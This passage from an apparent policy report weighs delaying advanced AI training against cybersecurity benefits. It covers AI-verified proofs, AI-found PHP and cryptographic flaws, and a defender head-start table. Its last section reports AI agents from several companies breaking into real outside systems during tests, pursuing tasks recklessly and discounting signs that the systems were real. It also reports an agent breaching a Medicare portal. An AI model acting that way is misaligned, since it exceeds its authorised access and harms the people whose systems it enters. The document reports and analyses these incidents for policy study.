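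People still have to confirm what a computer-checked proof proves. The committee on Yang–Mills found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

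In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Getting such proofs a few months later would therefore do little harm for now, because mathematicians already have more than they can absorb.

### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Delay matters more in computer security, where attackers look for the same flaws. On October 21, 2026, PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, December 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).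 By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The companies told the US government first and withheld the details (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026).

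A search program can do some of this work, with a model suggesting inputs that might crash a piece of software and a scorer running them to check. A developer could also reward short episodes that end in a confirmed crash. Combining several small flaws into a working attack takes longer, and defenders need to know whether flaws can be combined this way when they decide what to fix first. There is little evidence that long episodes help, and the KLong agent's small gain on security tasks came from training in a different field.

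Defenders benefit from having a capable model before attackers can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI put this gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use such a gap by giving vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. If a software team has 100 serious flaws that a frontier model can find, and can fix 15 a month, it would fix 90 of them in six months and all of them in seven.

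| Delay to the best closed models | Head start (months) | Flaws fixed in time | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 97 | 3 |
| 2 months | 4.5 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 months | 1.5 | 22 | 78 |

The calculation uses the earlier delay estimates for shorter tasks. For long tasks, the estimated delay is more than a year, and the head start would disappear. The calculation assumes that all the leading developers accept the restriction while open-weight models keep improving at the same pace. If only one developer held back, defenders could use another's models, as the PHP audits used models from two companies. The calculation also ignores distillation from the leading models, which open-weight developers rely on, so the restriction would slow them too.

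The number of fixes per month matters as much as the head start. A team that could fix 30 flaws a month would fix 100 in a little over three months, and a two-month delay would not harm it. Money for maintainers and faster updates could therefore make up for some of what defenders would lose.

### Breaches by the agents themselves

The same agents have broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment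 in those four cases.

Meta confirmed a similar intrusion into one company (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and Google confirmed intrusions into three (The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

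That makes at least nine intrusions by four companies' models within a few months, counting only those the companies found and disclosed. The known damage is small. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". Two critical flaws in PHP, which runs most websites, could have done far more harm, so the defensive benefit so far looks larger than the damage from breaches. This comparison is uncertain, because attackers might never have found the PHP flaws, and a more capable agent could do much more damage.

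It is also unclear how many of the nine the restriction would have prevented. Safety researchers expect outcome rewards to strengthen habits like pursuing a task past clear warning signs, but nobody has run the same tests on an agent trained without those rewards. Better isolation of the test systems would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents regardless of training, and would have hindered defenders much less than the restriction.
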